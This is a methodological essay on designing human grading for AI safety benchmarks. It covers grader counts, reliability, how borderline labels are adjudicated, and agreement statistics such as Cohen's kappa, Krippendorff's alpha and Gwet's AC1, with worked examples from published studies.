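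The developer doesn't know r before collecting scores, but can estimate it in a pilot. In *PainterBench*, Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026) did this for a benchmark of drawings by AI models, which crowd workers rated for creativity. Their pilot of 30 drawings gave a single-grader reliability of 0.33, which would require seven graders per drawing. A pilot that small is imprecise, so they used the lower end of its confidence range, 0.21, and hired 12. In the full study, agreement between individual graders was 0.25, and the average of 12 reached a reliability of 0.80. By the formula, seven graders would have reached 0.70.

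A reliable average can still be wrong. The formula assumes that graders are interchangeable and that their errors scatter around one underlying score, but the psychiatrists disagreed about whether a response had to remind the user that it came from an AI. Suppose half of all psychiatrists would give a response without the reminder a 2 and half would give it a 4. The average from nine psychiatrists will usually be near 3, and the average from 900 will be almost exactly 3, even though none of them would give the response a 3.

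A reliability of 0.75 means that the average ratings from another panel of the same size, drawn from the same pool, should correlate at about 0.75 with the first panel's. The graders in the pool may still be wrong, or may fall into two groups that mean different things by "safe". Clarifying the guide would help more with the second problem than adding six psychiatrists.

### Matching the majority or matching the spread of opinion

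According to The Decoder's April 2026 article *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, three to five graders per item are too few for a reliable benchmark, and at least ten are needed. The underlying study, by researchers at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, supports the minimum of ten for some measurements but not for others.

Grading designs are hard to test on real models because nobody knows for certain which model is better. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with a simulator fitted to real labels. Each simulated item has its own mix of likely answers, such as 70% "safe" and 30% "unsafe", and the simulator draws several human labels for the item from this mix. Model A draws its answers from the same mix, so it imitates the graders perfectly, while model B draws from a deliberately distorted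 mix. A good design reliably detects that A is better.

The researchers repeated this for budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels, with up to 500 graders per item. Their data included the DICES chatbot conversations, social media comments rated for toxicity, D3code (4,554 items rated for offensiveness by people in 21 countries) and tweets about jobs.

They scored the models in several ways, two of which show the trade-off clearly. *Accuracy* is the share of items on which a model's most common answer matches the graders' most common answer. *Total variation* compares how often the graders and the model gave each answer. If 60% of graders answer "unsafe" and a model answers "unsafe" 90% of the time, the item counts as a match for accuracy, but the total variation is 0.3.

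The table shows the smallest budget at which the difference had a p-value of 0.05 or less, and the number of graders per item that gave the lowest p-value at that budget.

| Data | Labels needed for accuracy | Best graders per item | Labels needed for total variation | Best graders per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
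| Job tweets, 5 possible answers | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, 12 possible answers | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For measuring accuracy, many items are usually better than many graders per item, because accuracy uses only the most common answer to each item. Once a few graders have identified that answer, more graders rarely change it, and the developer could have used their labels on new items. The exception is the question with 12 possible answers, where finding the most common one may take many labels.

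Adding graders per item also helps the worse model, B, in this simulation, because each model answers an item as many times as there are graders, and B's most common answer can be right even when many of its individual answers are wrong. In one set of simulations with 2,500 labels in total on the toxicity data, A scored higher than B 86% of the time with one label on each of 2,500 items, 65% with ten labels on each of 250 items, and 41% with 100 labels on each of 25 items. Ties probably explain part of the last figure, since two models can easily get the same number of matches on 25 items.

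Total variation needs more graders because it depends on getting the percentages right for each item. With three graders, the share choosing a given label can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. If opinion on a response is evenly split, that share will be off by about 17 points or more, however many other items are graded.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) explains a similar difference for numerical scores. Suppose one model's error on an item is 0.10 and another's is 0.12. If new graders change the first error to 0.11, the first model still wins the item, so the win count stays the same, but the average error changes. Extra graders therefore steady the average error more than the win count. With 1,000 items, the researchers needed at least 25 graders per item to detect a difference in average error.

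### How far to trust the number ten

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, their own account of the Google research, Korn and Welty (2026) write that practitioners "often need more than 10 raters per item" to reflect human nuance, but they recommend more items when the goal is to match the majority vote. The Decoder's article also explains this distinction, but its summary of key points gives ten as a general minimum. A developer who followed the summary could spend most of a budget on labels that hardly affect an accuracy score.

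Even for total variation, the results in the table aren't a practical plan, because 500 labels with eighty graders per conversation cover only about six conversations, too few to include even the main kinds of harm. The best number of graders also depends on the statistical goal. On DICES, eighty graders gave the lowest p-value, but seven gave the narrowest confidence interval for the difference between the models. In the toxicity simulations with 2,500 labels, the right model scored better on total variation 86% of the time with one grader per item and 87% of the time with 250, so the advantage of a large panel was clearer in the p-values.

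The budgets also look small because model B was much worse than model A. Real models may be closer in quality, and small differences take far more labels to detect. In Homan and colleagues' simulations of average error on the toxicity data, the required budget rose from 500 to 2,000 labels when they halved the size of the distortion, and to 10,000 when they halved it again. Some of the benefit of more "responses per item" comes from sampling each model's answers more often, which takes no human labour. Pandita and colleagues didn't test their recommendations on newly collected labels because their lab couldn't afford to.

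### When the same people grade many items

Both sets of simulations treat every label as coming from a new person. Real graders label many items, and a strict grader is strict on all of them, so 1,000 labels from ten people contain less information than 1,000 labels from 1,000 people. A follow-up paper, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, May 2026), measured how much this matters.

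They drew items and graders at random from real datasets, allowing repeats, instead of generating labels from a fitted distribution. In one version, the same graders labelled every item in a simulated study, so any habit of strictness or leniency affected all the items. In the other, they drew new graders for each item, so those habits could average out. They ran both versions on DICES, where every grader had labelled every conversation.

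The evidence was weaker when the simulation tracked individual graders. With 5,000 labels, the p-value for accuracy was 0.045 with tracking and 0.019 without it. For average error in the shares of each answer, tracking raised the best number of graders per conversation from 40 to 100, the largest number tested. When the models were made more alike, the difference in accuracy became significant at 25,000 labels without tracking, but wasn't significant even at 50,000 with it.

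In the toxicity dataset, separate teams of graders each labelled a batch of 20 comments, which is a more common arrangement. When the simulation kept the teams together, the number of labels needed rose from 500 to 2,500 for accuracy and from 500 to 1,000 for average error. More labels were needed because one team may happen to be harsh and another lenient, which adds variation. The best number of graders per comment rose from 9 to 20 for average error but stayed at 1 for accuracy.

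The follow-up doesn't fully agree with the earlier study. On DICES, its best design for accuracy used 40 graders per conversation, even without tracking, whereas the earlier simulator favoured one. The methods differ, and DICES has only 350 conversations, so a simulated study of 5,000 single-graded items has to reuse each conversation about 14 times. The researchers acknowledge that resampling a limited pool is an imperfect substitute for collecting more labels. The exact numbers are therefore uncertain, but it is plausible that a power calculation overestimates power when it ignores who graded what.

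### Why single labels can give steadier rankings

An earlier result seems to contradict the advice to hire more graders. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) asked how to compare machine translation systems so that a second study would rank them the same way. Professional translators marked the errors in each translation, which a formula turned into a score. The data covered 181 documents, with 15 systems translating into German and 13 into Chinese. Three translators graded each system's version of each document.

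The researchers repeatedly drew smaller simulated studies from these ratings. They then compared pairs of these studies, checking whether every statistically significant difference in the first had the same direction in the second. With the same number of ratings, rankings were consistently more stable when graders rated a set of documents once than when they rated half as many documents twice.

This worked even though the translators often disagreed. Two translators' rankings of the Chinese systems had an average correlation of only 0.29 on a single document, but 0.85 across all the documents they had both graded. The ranking depended only on the totals, where disagreements about single documents largely cancelled out.

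Riley and colleagues therefore measured something different from total variation. A ranking can be right even if many individual scores are wrong, as long as the errors don't systematically favour one system. Total variation is meant to describe opinion on each item, so errors on one item can't cancel out errors on another. The translation study also compared only one grader with two, so it can't show whether 25 or 100 graders would be useful for another purpose.

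Giving one translator every system's version of a document to rate also made the rankings much more stable than assigning translations without restriction, and roughly doubled their stability for German. A strict translator then marks down every system on that document, which leaves their order mostly unchanged. The equivalent in a safety benchmark is to give one grader every model's response to the same prompt.

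The findings may not apply to inexperienced safety graders, and Riley and colleagues didn't study absolute quality.

Even a developer who cares about disagreement may do better to spread labels across many items than to concentrate them on a few. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used datasets of emotions in speech and dialogue to test how well a few labels predict a whole panel's votes. In one dataset, the first additional label on an item reduced the forecast error by 0.583 units and the next by only 0.221. Spreading a fixed budget across items did better than concentrating it on a smaller set in all 15 comparisons, and the difference was significant in 14. The aim was to forecast opinion across the whole dataset, and knowing a few items in detail doesn't help much in forecasting votes on items with hardly any labels.

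### Dividing 1,000 labels by purpose

To rank five models, a developer can collect one label for each model's response to each of 200 prompts. The same grader should label all five responses to a prompt, and several graders should share the prompts equally. This design follows the translation evidence most closely. If the graders are new to the work, the developer can run a pilot in which several of them label the same responses, to check whether they are consistent enough for single labels.

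To estimate one model's unsafe rate with 1,000 labels, the developer can have 700 responses labeled once and another 100, chosen at random, labeled three times, with the work spread over several graders. The margin around a rate of 10% is then ±2.1 points, compared with ±1.9 for 1,000 responses labeled once, but the developer can also measure how often graders disagree. If each grader is independently wrong 10% of the time, any two will disagree on about 18% of the items they share, a sign that the raw unsafe rate may be far too high. If the expected unsafe rate is lower than the graders' error rate, every response needs at least three labels.

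To describe disagreement, the developer could have 25 people label the same 40 responses. The margin on each response's share of "unsafe" labels would still be about ±20 points when opinion is evenly split. The simulations often favour larger panels, but with 100 graders the budget would cover only ten responses. Comparing two groups of people with the same precision requires 25 graders from each group, which reduces the number of responses to 20. The dataset should record who gave each label, so that later users can tell a divisive response from a strict grader.

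## Settling borderline cases

The phishing-training item has two "unsafe" labels and one "safe". If the benchmark needs a single reference label, someone has to reduce the three to one, a step called adjudication. A majority vote is quick, but it gives "unsafe" whether the third grader had a considered objection or clicked the wrong button.

### Finding the cause of a dispute

In *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) surveyed research on why people disagree about toxic online comments. They sort the causes into differences between graders, difficulties in the comment, unclear instructions and chance. They also distinguish disagreement that shrinks when graders get more context, expertise or time from disagreement that remains regardless.

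Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, use a simpler scheme for safety labels, with three causes of disagreement. Graders may misunderstand the task or do it badly, which calls for training and quality control. The policy may be ambiguous, which calls for clearer wording. Or graders may hold different views about harm, and the developer has to decide how to accommodate them. Zhang and colleagues count missing context as a kind of unclear instruction, but the table lists it separately because clearer instructions don't give graders the missing information.

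| Cause | How it could split the graders of the phishing item | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | One grader skimmed the template and missed the notes explaining each trick | Show the same grader the item again |
| Unclear rule | The guide forbids responses that "enable" fraud but doesn't say whether a generic template counts | Add a sentence to the guide and regrade similar items |
| Missing context | One grader saw the reply without the user's remark about staff training | Supply the context, or tell graders what to assume |
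| Difference of values | The graders read the rule and the reply the same way but weigh better training against possible misuse differently | Decide openly whose judgement counts, or report the split |

A developer can check these causes in order, starting with the one that takes the least effort to check. First, the graders look at the item again without being told that anyone disagreed. If the labels still differ, each grader points to the words in the response and the rule that decided their label. Different readings of a word such as "enable" indicate an unclear rule, and different guesses about who the user is indicate missing context. If each grader can fairly explain the others' reading and still disagrees, the cause is probably a difference in values.

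In Zhang and colleagues' survey, some raters mark a comment as toxic as soon as they see a swear word. The words "phishing email" in the template could have the same effect. Raters also disagree about comments that quote abuse to criticise it, and the template similarly reproduces a trick to teach people to spot it.

Asking for reasons takes time, and people can't always explain their decisions accurately. Oesterling and colleagues therefore infer each grader's working rules from the labels alone. They list concepts such as "model changes the subject", have a language model mark which ones appear in each conversation, and find the combinations that best predict when a grader chooses "unsafe". They then compare the grader's rules with rules fitted to the benchmark's reference labels.

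An analysis of the DICES conversations found that some graders chose "unsafe" because of what the user had written, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. The analysis classed this as a misunderstanding. Other graders objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The policy didn't clearly cover either case. The analysis included the 19 graders whom the DICES researchers had removed, so some of the misunderstandings may be carelessness. Labels alone can't show whether a grader misread the task or sincerely thought that a cheerful reply to a racist remark was harmful.

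Unclear rules and differences of values overlap, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge. If the developer adds "accept a stated training purpose" to the guide, they put helping honest trainers ahead of frustrating people who lie about being trainers, even though the addition looks like a clarification. The developer should record it as a policy decision, because the grader who chose "unsafe" made no mistake.

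### Majority votes and deciding graders

A majority vote favors the most common view among the graders, so whoever recruits them can influence the result. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES had distinctive rules that picked out conversations the group called unsafe but the overall majority called safe. Groups could differ on details as specific as a chatbot suggesting tea for a cough, which college-educated graders objected to and those with a high-school education or less accepted.

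Votes can also end in a tie. *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, used three graders per item at one stage, and on 152 of 3,600 items all three chose different labels. Benchmarks should record how many graders chose each label. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of risk awareness in AI agents, reports 165 unanimous items, 67 with a majority and 11 ties. With counts for each item, a user can recalculate a score on the unanimous items and see whether the result depends on the close ones.

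The second procedure gives the decision to an extra grader. *SafeTutors* sent its three-way splits to a senior researcher in learning sciences, and a senior reviewer set the final labels for *IndicSafe*. This uses expertise where it is most useful, but it also means that one person decides the labels for the hardest items in the benchmark. If that person is lenient, disputes tend to end in lenient labels. The bias grows if the person sees the earlier labels and knows who gave them.

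The developer should keep the deciding label separate from the original ones, along with the reason for it and a description of the expertise of the person who chose it. *AURA-Eval* kept the labels separate. Overwriting the original labels would have made the graders appear to agree on everything.

### Discussion to consensus

When graders talk until they agree, the most senior, confident or patient grader has the most influence. Discussion helps catch slips, because one grader can point to a sentence that another missed. On a question of values, it may only show who gives way first. Graders should record independent labels before talking, as DiagSafe's experts did. The developer should keep those labels, the label agreed after discussion, and the argument behind any change.

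*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) tested whether AI tutors give in to students who are wrong. Two LLM judges disagreed on 530 responses, and the authors discussed each one until they reached a consensus. They labelled 520 as sycophancy and ten as passes. A rule that counted every disputed response as sycophancy would have given nearly the same result without any discussion, though the authors' labels may well be right.

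A check of 100 random responses on which the judges had agreed also led to ten being changed from a pass to sycophancy. Reviewing only the disputes would have missed these errors, so a developer should always send some undisputed items to review.

Adjudicators who discuss disputed items also need a fallback rule for when they still disagree, and that rule can take the decision away from them. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) re-examined labels in datasets that test whether models can detect false or unsupported statements. Two human adjudicators labelled disputed items independently and then discussed them. If they still disagreed, a majority vote decided among five labels: theirs, the dataset's original label and the predictions of two language models. With yes-or-no labels, the two humans' votes cancel out, so if both models disagree with the dataset, their label wins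 3–2, even though the study is measuring those same models' accuracy.

### Defaults and exclusions

A default rule settles every dispute in the same direction, so whoever writes it decides the disputed cases before anyone has read them. Its advantage is that readers know the direction of the bias. Defaulting to the milder grade supports a claim that *at least* a given number of responses were harmful, and *Beyond Belief* took this approach by using the lower of two grades. Defaulting to the stricter grade suits a screening test in which missing a harmful response is worse than a false alarm.

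False alarms add up under a stricter default, as they do under DiagSafe's "at least one" rule, but here they increase with each extra grader. If one "unsafe" label is enough to fail a response and each grader independently flags 5% of safe responses by mistake, three graders would fail about 14% of them and ten would fail 40%. The developer should publish how many labels came from the default, so that readers can reverse it.

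Excluding disputed items lets graders remove an item by disagreeing about it. The remaining items are easier to grade, so agreement rises even if nobody has improved the guide. *AURA-Eval* dropped eight samples, four because the scenario was ambiguous and contained no clear user request, and four because several labels were defensible. A scenario with no clear request is a faulty test item, but an item with several defensible labels may be the kind of case that users of the benchmark will meet.

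*SafeTutors* handled the distinction between invalid and borderline questions well. Of 57 questions on which two stages of its review conflicted, the researchers removed 21 that didn't test the intended risk. They kept and flagged the other 36, which were valid but fitted more than one risk category. STREAM's example combines two procedures, discussion and then exclusion. Whichever procedure is used, the record should list each excluded item and the reason, because a single "remove" button can cover several reasons. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) gave graders one flag for prompts that were nonsensical, repeated or too ambiguous, and also for any they preferred not to label. The researchers discarded 222 of 1,946 annotations, mainly because of this flag. The total doesn't show how many prompts were borderline and how many the graders simply preferred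 not to label.

### How the rule changed the result in DisaBench

In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) tested three models on 175 prompts about disability. Some were hostile, such as a request for reasons why people with visual impairments shouldn't vote. Others were everyday questions, such as how a blind person can cook an egg, which a model might answer by advising them to touch the hot pan. Four graders with experience of disability shared the 525 prompt-response pairs, and two graded each pair. They agreed on 382 pairs and disagreed on 143, with an average kappa of 0.31.

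A fifth person, who couldn't see which model had written a response or who had graded it, settled the 143 disputed pairs, calling 57 harmful and 86 safe. The other graders had agreed that 67 pairs were harmful (17.5% of 382). Readers can use these counts to calculate the harm rate under other rules for settling disputes.

| Rule for the 143 disputed pairs | Harm rate | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
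| Treat all as safe | 12.8% | Arithmetic: 67 of 525 |
| Leave them out | 17.5% | Kim and colleagues |
| Let the fifth grader decide | 23.6% | Kim and colleagues |
| Treat all as harmful | 40.0% | Arithmetic: 210 of 525 |

The same responses and original labels can give a rate anywhere from 12.8% to 40.0%, depending on how borderline cases are settled. That 27-point range is wider than the 16-point gap between the worst and best models after the fifth grader's decisions, which put Llama 4 Maverick at 32.0%, Grok-3 at 22.9% and Phi-4 at 16.0%.

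The models rank in the same order under both published rules, so comparisons within the study are fairly reliable. Comparing figures across studies is riskier because the studies may use different rules. Grok-3's rate was 17.1% on agreed pairs alone, and Phi-4's was 16.0% after adjudication. If one paper reported the first figure and another reported the second, the models would look almost equally safe, although Grok-3's rate was about seven points higher under either rule.

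Leaving out disputed pairs also skews the harm rate downward, because the fifth grader found harm in 40% of them, more than twice the rate among the agreed pairs. The fifth grader was an expert in red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) but had no lived experience of disability. Kim and colleagues report that this person flagged fewer subtle harms than graders whose experience matched the subject. If those graders were right, the true figure could be above 23.6%. Kim and colleagues recommend using several adjudicators in future to measure how reliable the decisions are.

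Agreement was lowest on pity (a kappa of 0.09) and on ignoring a disability where it matters (0.18). Kim and colleagues attribute this to real differences within the disability community, because the same rubric produced much better agreement on physical harm. That argument is incomplete, since a rubric can be clearer about physical harm than about pity. Clarifying the section on pity and grading those responses again would be a better test of their explanation.

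### Rewriting the rule and grading again

This procedure treats disputes as evidence about the guide, and gives power to the guide's author. The new rule may fit the disputed items too closely. A developer who has just argued about the phishing template might write "allow templates that explain their tricks", which would allow a polished fake bank notice with one explanatory note at the bottom. The developer therefore needs to test the rule on new items and have every item it affects regraded, including those the graders had agreed on, because their reasons for agreeing may no longer apply. The developer should keep both versions of the guide and both sets of labels.

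Settling borderline cases takes the least work early on. For AIMS, a dataset of people's judgements about users' intentions, Ferrao and colleagues had all six graders label the same 30 prompts before finalising the labelling guide.

For the rest of AIMS, new graders, all university students, relabelled 1,275 hard prompts from WildGuardMix, the dataset built for WildGuard. The paper is inconsistent about how the researchers chose these prompts. The main text describes them as prompts that a group of three classifiers gave a 35% to 65% chance of harm. An appendix describes them as prompts that a strong guard model, an automated safety filter, had misclassified. By either account, the prompts were unusually difficult.

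Graders saw only the prompt, described the user's aim in a sentence and chose one of four labels from "Completely Safe" to "Completely Harmful". Kappa was 0.55 after the researchers reduced these labels to safe or harmful. The new label differed from the original on 27.5% of prompts, with 15.2% changing from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe.

If the two labels were about equally common, a kappa of 0.55 means that two AIMS graders disagreed on roughly 22% of the prompts they shared. The old labels therefore differed from the new graders' labels only slightly more often than the new graders' labels differed from one another, so these changes don't mean that 27.5% of the original labels were wrong.

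To test whether the new labels were more useful, the researchers trained the same safety classifier on the same prompts with each set of labels. They measured F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts the classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. F1 rose from 0.800 with the original labels to 0.811 with the new ones, and to 0.822 when they added the graders' descriptions of users' aims. For two other classifiers in the paper, the 95% margin around a score is about 0.012 either way, so the 0.011 gain from the new labels alone could easily be chance. The results are weak evidence that regrading corrected errors, but they suggest that recording what graders thought the user wanted may help as much as changing their labels.

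### Sending only suspicious labels to review

Graders can't discuss every item in a large benchmark, so some developers use a rule to decide which labels need a second look. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* for HAJailBench, a set of 11,100 responses to attempts to get round models' safeguards. They graded the responses themselves.

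One human grader and two LLM judges scored each response from 1 (completely safe) to 10 (completely unsafe). If the highest and lowest of the three scores were more than two points apart, two more people reviewed the response without seeing the models' scores. The final score used only the human scores, which the researchers grouped into safe (1–4), suspicious (5–6) and unsafe (7–10) bands. It was the average of the scores in the band that had the most, so scores of 3, 7 and 9 would become 8. If each band received one score, the final score was 5 or 6, depending on the overall average.

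Keeping evenly split cases in the middle is more honest than forcing them to one side, and hiding the models' scores limits anchoring. But a gap of more than two points between scores triggers a review, whether or not the label is in doubt. If the person gives a 6 and both models give an 8, the gap is exactly two, so nobody reviews the response, even though the models' scores mean "unsafe" and the person's doesn't. Scores of 1, 1 and 4 trigger a review although all three mean "safe".

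The trigger also gives the two LLM judges some hidden influence over the final labels. A human score close to both of theirs is kept without review, while a distant one goes to two more people, who may change it. Mistakes that the first grader shares with the models therefore stay in the labels, and other mistakes are more likely to be corrected. This probably makes the models look more accurate when someone tests them against the final labels, as Lin and colleagues do with one of the two, GPT-4o.

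### Weighting graders by their estimated errors

In 1979, Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published a statistical alternative to counting votes. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains that they originally wanted to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers. They assumed that each item has a true label that nobody can see, and that each grader makes each kind of error at a fixed rate. One grader might miss 5% of unsafe responses, while another wrongly flags 40% of safe ones.

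The calculation usually starts with the majority labels and uses them to estimate each grader's errors. It then uses those errors to recalculate the probability of each label on each item, re-estimates the errors from the new probabilities, and repeats until the numbers settle. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the step that combines the labels, which in words is:

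**probability that the true label is k ∝ (share of items whose true label is k) × (for each grader, the chance of giving the label they gave if k is true, all multiplied together)**

A majority vote can favor the less likely label when some graders are more accurate than others. Suppose graders A and B call a phishing template unsafe and C calls it safe. A and B each catch 90% of unsafe items but wrongly flag 40% of safe ones, while C catches 95% and wrongly flags 5%. Half of all items are unsafe, and the graders make errors independently. If the template is unsafe, the chance of these three labels is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.0405. If it is safe, the chance is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95, or 0.152. The probability that the template is unsafe is therefore 0.0405 / (0.0405 + 0.152), or about 21%.

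This can improve on a majority vote when graders make different kinds of mistakes, but it depends on strong assumptions. The main one, according to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), is that graders err independently once the true label is fixed. If A and B learned the same misreading of "enable" in a calibration session, they will keep agreeing, which will raise the model's estimates of their accuracy and make C, who read the rule correctly, look error-prone.

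*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) notes the further assumptions that a grader's behaviour does not drift over time and that it depends on an item only through the item's true label. Under the second assumption, a grader is as likely to miss a recipe for nerve gas as a borderline training template. An extension called GLAD, also described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, adds a number for how easy each item is. As that number approaches zero, even the best grader's chance of being right falls towards 50%, so anyone's label on the item adds little information to the model. With few labels per grader, the original model can also fit chance patterns as if they were real habits. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) presents simpler versions intended to reduce this problem.

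The most serious problem for safety labels is that the model cannot represent a legitimate difference of values. If a small group consistently finds harm where most graders don't, the model treats the difference as error. A majority vote would overrule the group on each disputed item, but this model can also reduce the influence of the group's members on items where they don't particularly disagree. A developer who uses the method should publish the estimated error patterns and the original labels. The patterns may be most useful for finding graders to talk to, and *TrueLabel + Confusions* suggests using them to guide training and revise instructions.

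### One reference label or the full spread

The remaining option is to leave the dispute unsettled and publish how many graders chose each label. Whoever uses the data can then decide how to combine the labels. Bias remains, because the figures include graders' mistakes and the percentages depend on who joined the pool. The developer therefore has to keep each grader's labels and a description of the pool.

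*Whose Values?* (2025), a study of values expressed in social media posts, contrasts the long-standing practice of combining labels into a "ground truth" with a perspectivist approach, which treats differences between graders as meaningful. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) describes subjective tasks as having several valid ground truths. It also mentions a preference for the term "human label variation" over "disagreement", which suggests that at least one person is wrong.

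Supporters of a single label can reply that when graders disagree about safety, one of them is often factually wrong. If three graders split 2–1 over whether a procedure would produce a toxic gas, publishing "67% unsafe" makes a gap in their knowledge look like a difference of opinion. A policy also has to either permit or forbid a response, and a company deciding whether to release a model can't act on a percentage without choosing a cutoff.

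Perspectivists don't have to treat errors as opinions. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* distinguishes plausible differences from mistakes caused by misread guidelines or inattention, so a developer could remove the mistakes and publish the rest. But deciding which labels are mistakes is itself a form of adjudication. Perspectivists can still leave the cutoff to whoever uses the labels, since anyone can calculate a majority label from the full set but can't recover the full set from the majority label. A company that needs a yes or no can choose its own cutoff and report it.

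Some evidence suggests that the extra information is useful. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) trained models to identify how two pieces of text are connected, for example as cause and effect. It supports earlier findings that training on the spread of labels can improve predictions even of the single majority label. A model trained on single labels was also poor at predicting the spread. The task is unrelated to harm, though, and a method that improves training won't necessarily improve scoring.

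The most practical objection is that each item has few graders. If two out of three label an item "unsafe", the 95% confidence interval for the share of a wider pool who would do the same runs from about 9% to 99%. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that these distributions are uncertain and suggests publishing such intervals with them. That would be honest, but on most items the interval would mainly reflect the small number of graders.

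Publishing individual labels can also expose the graders. Kim and colleagues are withholding DisaBench's annotations to protect their graders' privacy, a reasonable concern when four people judge material close to their own disabilities. Publishing only the number of votes for each label would reduce the risk, but would also hide whether the same person dissented every time.

Keeping the spread of graders' labels is easier to justify than making it the official score. A prescriptive benchmark still needs one reference label per item. For the phishing template, the policy's owner can supply that label by ruling on whether such templates are allowed. The original labels can accompany it to show where graders struggled. A descriptive benchmark, by contrast, reports the spread as its result.

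## Calculating agreement between graders

Even when graders have labelled independently, the agreement figure depends heavily on the statistic used. If two graders agree on 85% of 200 responses, their kappa could be 0.70 or 0.17, depending on how many responses they called unsafe. Gwet's AC1, another agreement coefficient, is 0.82 for the same labels that give a kappa of 0.17.

Researchers have dozens of coefficients to choose from. *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) describes a comparison in which 20 of them gave significantly different results on the same datasets. Krippendorff's alpha has dominated in communication research, and Cohen's kappa in most other fields.

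### The formulas

*Percentage agreement* is the share of items with matching labels. With more than two graders, it is usually averaged over all pairs of graders. The three graders of the phishing template form three pairs, and only the two who chose "unsafe" match, so agreement on that item is 33%. Some papers instead report the share of items on which all graders agree, which counts the template as 0%.

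Klein (2018), in *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata*, shows that most chance-corrected coefficients share one formula:

**coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Chance-corrected agreement coefficients divide the agreement that graders achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance. They differ mainly in how they estimate chance agreement.

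*Cohen's kappa*, from 1960, is for two graders who both label the whole set. For each label, it multiplies the two graders' rates of using that label, then adds up the results:

**chance agreement = sum over labels of (grader A's rate × grader B's rate)**

If grader A labels 10% of responses unsafe and grader B labels 20% unsafe, their chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.74. This is how often they would be expected to agree if each assigned labels at random in those proportions.

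*Fleiss's kappa*, from 1971, works for any number of graders, and different people can label different items. It pools everyone's labels and squares each label's share:

**chance agreement = sum over labels of (share of all labels)²**

Klein points out that Fleiss's kappa, despite its name, generalises an older coefficient, Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. The two kappas give different values when one grader uses a label more often than the other.

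*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives the general form as

**alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)**

Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement between labels on the same item with the disagreement expected between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. Any mismatch between categories counts as 1, but on a severity scale, a mismatch can count for more when the scores are further apart. When the labels are categories and none are missing, alpha differs from Fleiss's kappa only by a small correction for sample size.

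*Gwet's AC1* uses a different account of chance. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, reasons that graders can agree by chance only if at least one of them is guessing, and that they guess on only some items. When someone does guess between two labels, the labels match half the time. He estimates the probability of guessing as 4π(1 − π), where π is the share of all labels that are "unsafe". This estimate is 1 when the labels are evenly split and falls towards 0 as one label becomes dominant. Half of it gives

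**chance agreement = 2 × π × (1 − π)**

With q possible labels, the formula becomes the sum of π(1 − π) over all labels, divided by q − 1. *AC2* extends AC1 to severity scales by giving partial credit when graders choose ratings that are close but not identical.

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is for numerical scores. One common version is

**ICC = item variance / (item variance + grader variance + residual variance)**

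This version measures absolute agreement, so it falls if one grader is stricter than another. A consistency version leaves out the grader variance. Suppose grader A scores three responses 2, 3 and 4, and grader B scores them 3, 4 and 5. The consistency ICC is 1 because both graders put the responses in the same order with the same gaps, but the absolute ICC is 0.67 because B always scores one point higher. An unsafe rate depends on strictness, so a benchmark that publishes one needs the absolute version. Papers often report only an "ICC", so readers can't tell which version was used.

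| Statistic | Graders | Labels | Missing labels | Assumption about chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Two, or an average over pairs | Any | Uses items with at least two labels | None |
| Cohen's kappa | The same two throughout | Categories, or ordered scores with weights | Usually drops items that lack a label | Each grader hands out labels at their own usual rates |
| Fleiss's kappa | Two or more, who may change between items | Categories | Original version needs equal numbers per item; later versions allow gaps | Everyone draws labels from one shared pool |
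| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more, who may change between items | Categories, ranks or numbers | Allows gaps, but drops items with one label | Labels fall on items at random |
| AC1 and AC2 | Two or more, who may change between items | AC1 for categories, AC2 for ordered or numerical scores | Allow gaps | Graders guess on some items, and less often when one label dominates |
| ICC | Two or more | Numbers | Basic formula needs complete data; statistical models can handle gaps | No model of guessing; 0 means items explain none of the variation |

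### Two sets of labels with 85% agreement

Suppose two graders label 200 responses from one model and 200 from a much safer model. They split on 30 responses in each set.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say unsafe | 85 | 5 |
| Both say safe | 85 | 165 |
| Only grader A says unsafe | 15 | 15 |
| Only grader B says unsafe | 15 | 15 |
| **Percentage agreement** | 85% | 85% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.70 | 0.17 |
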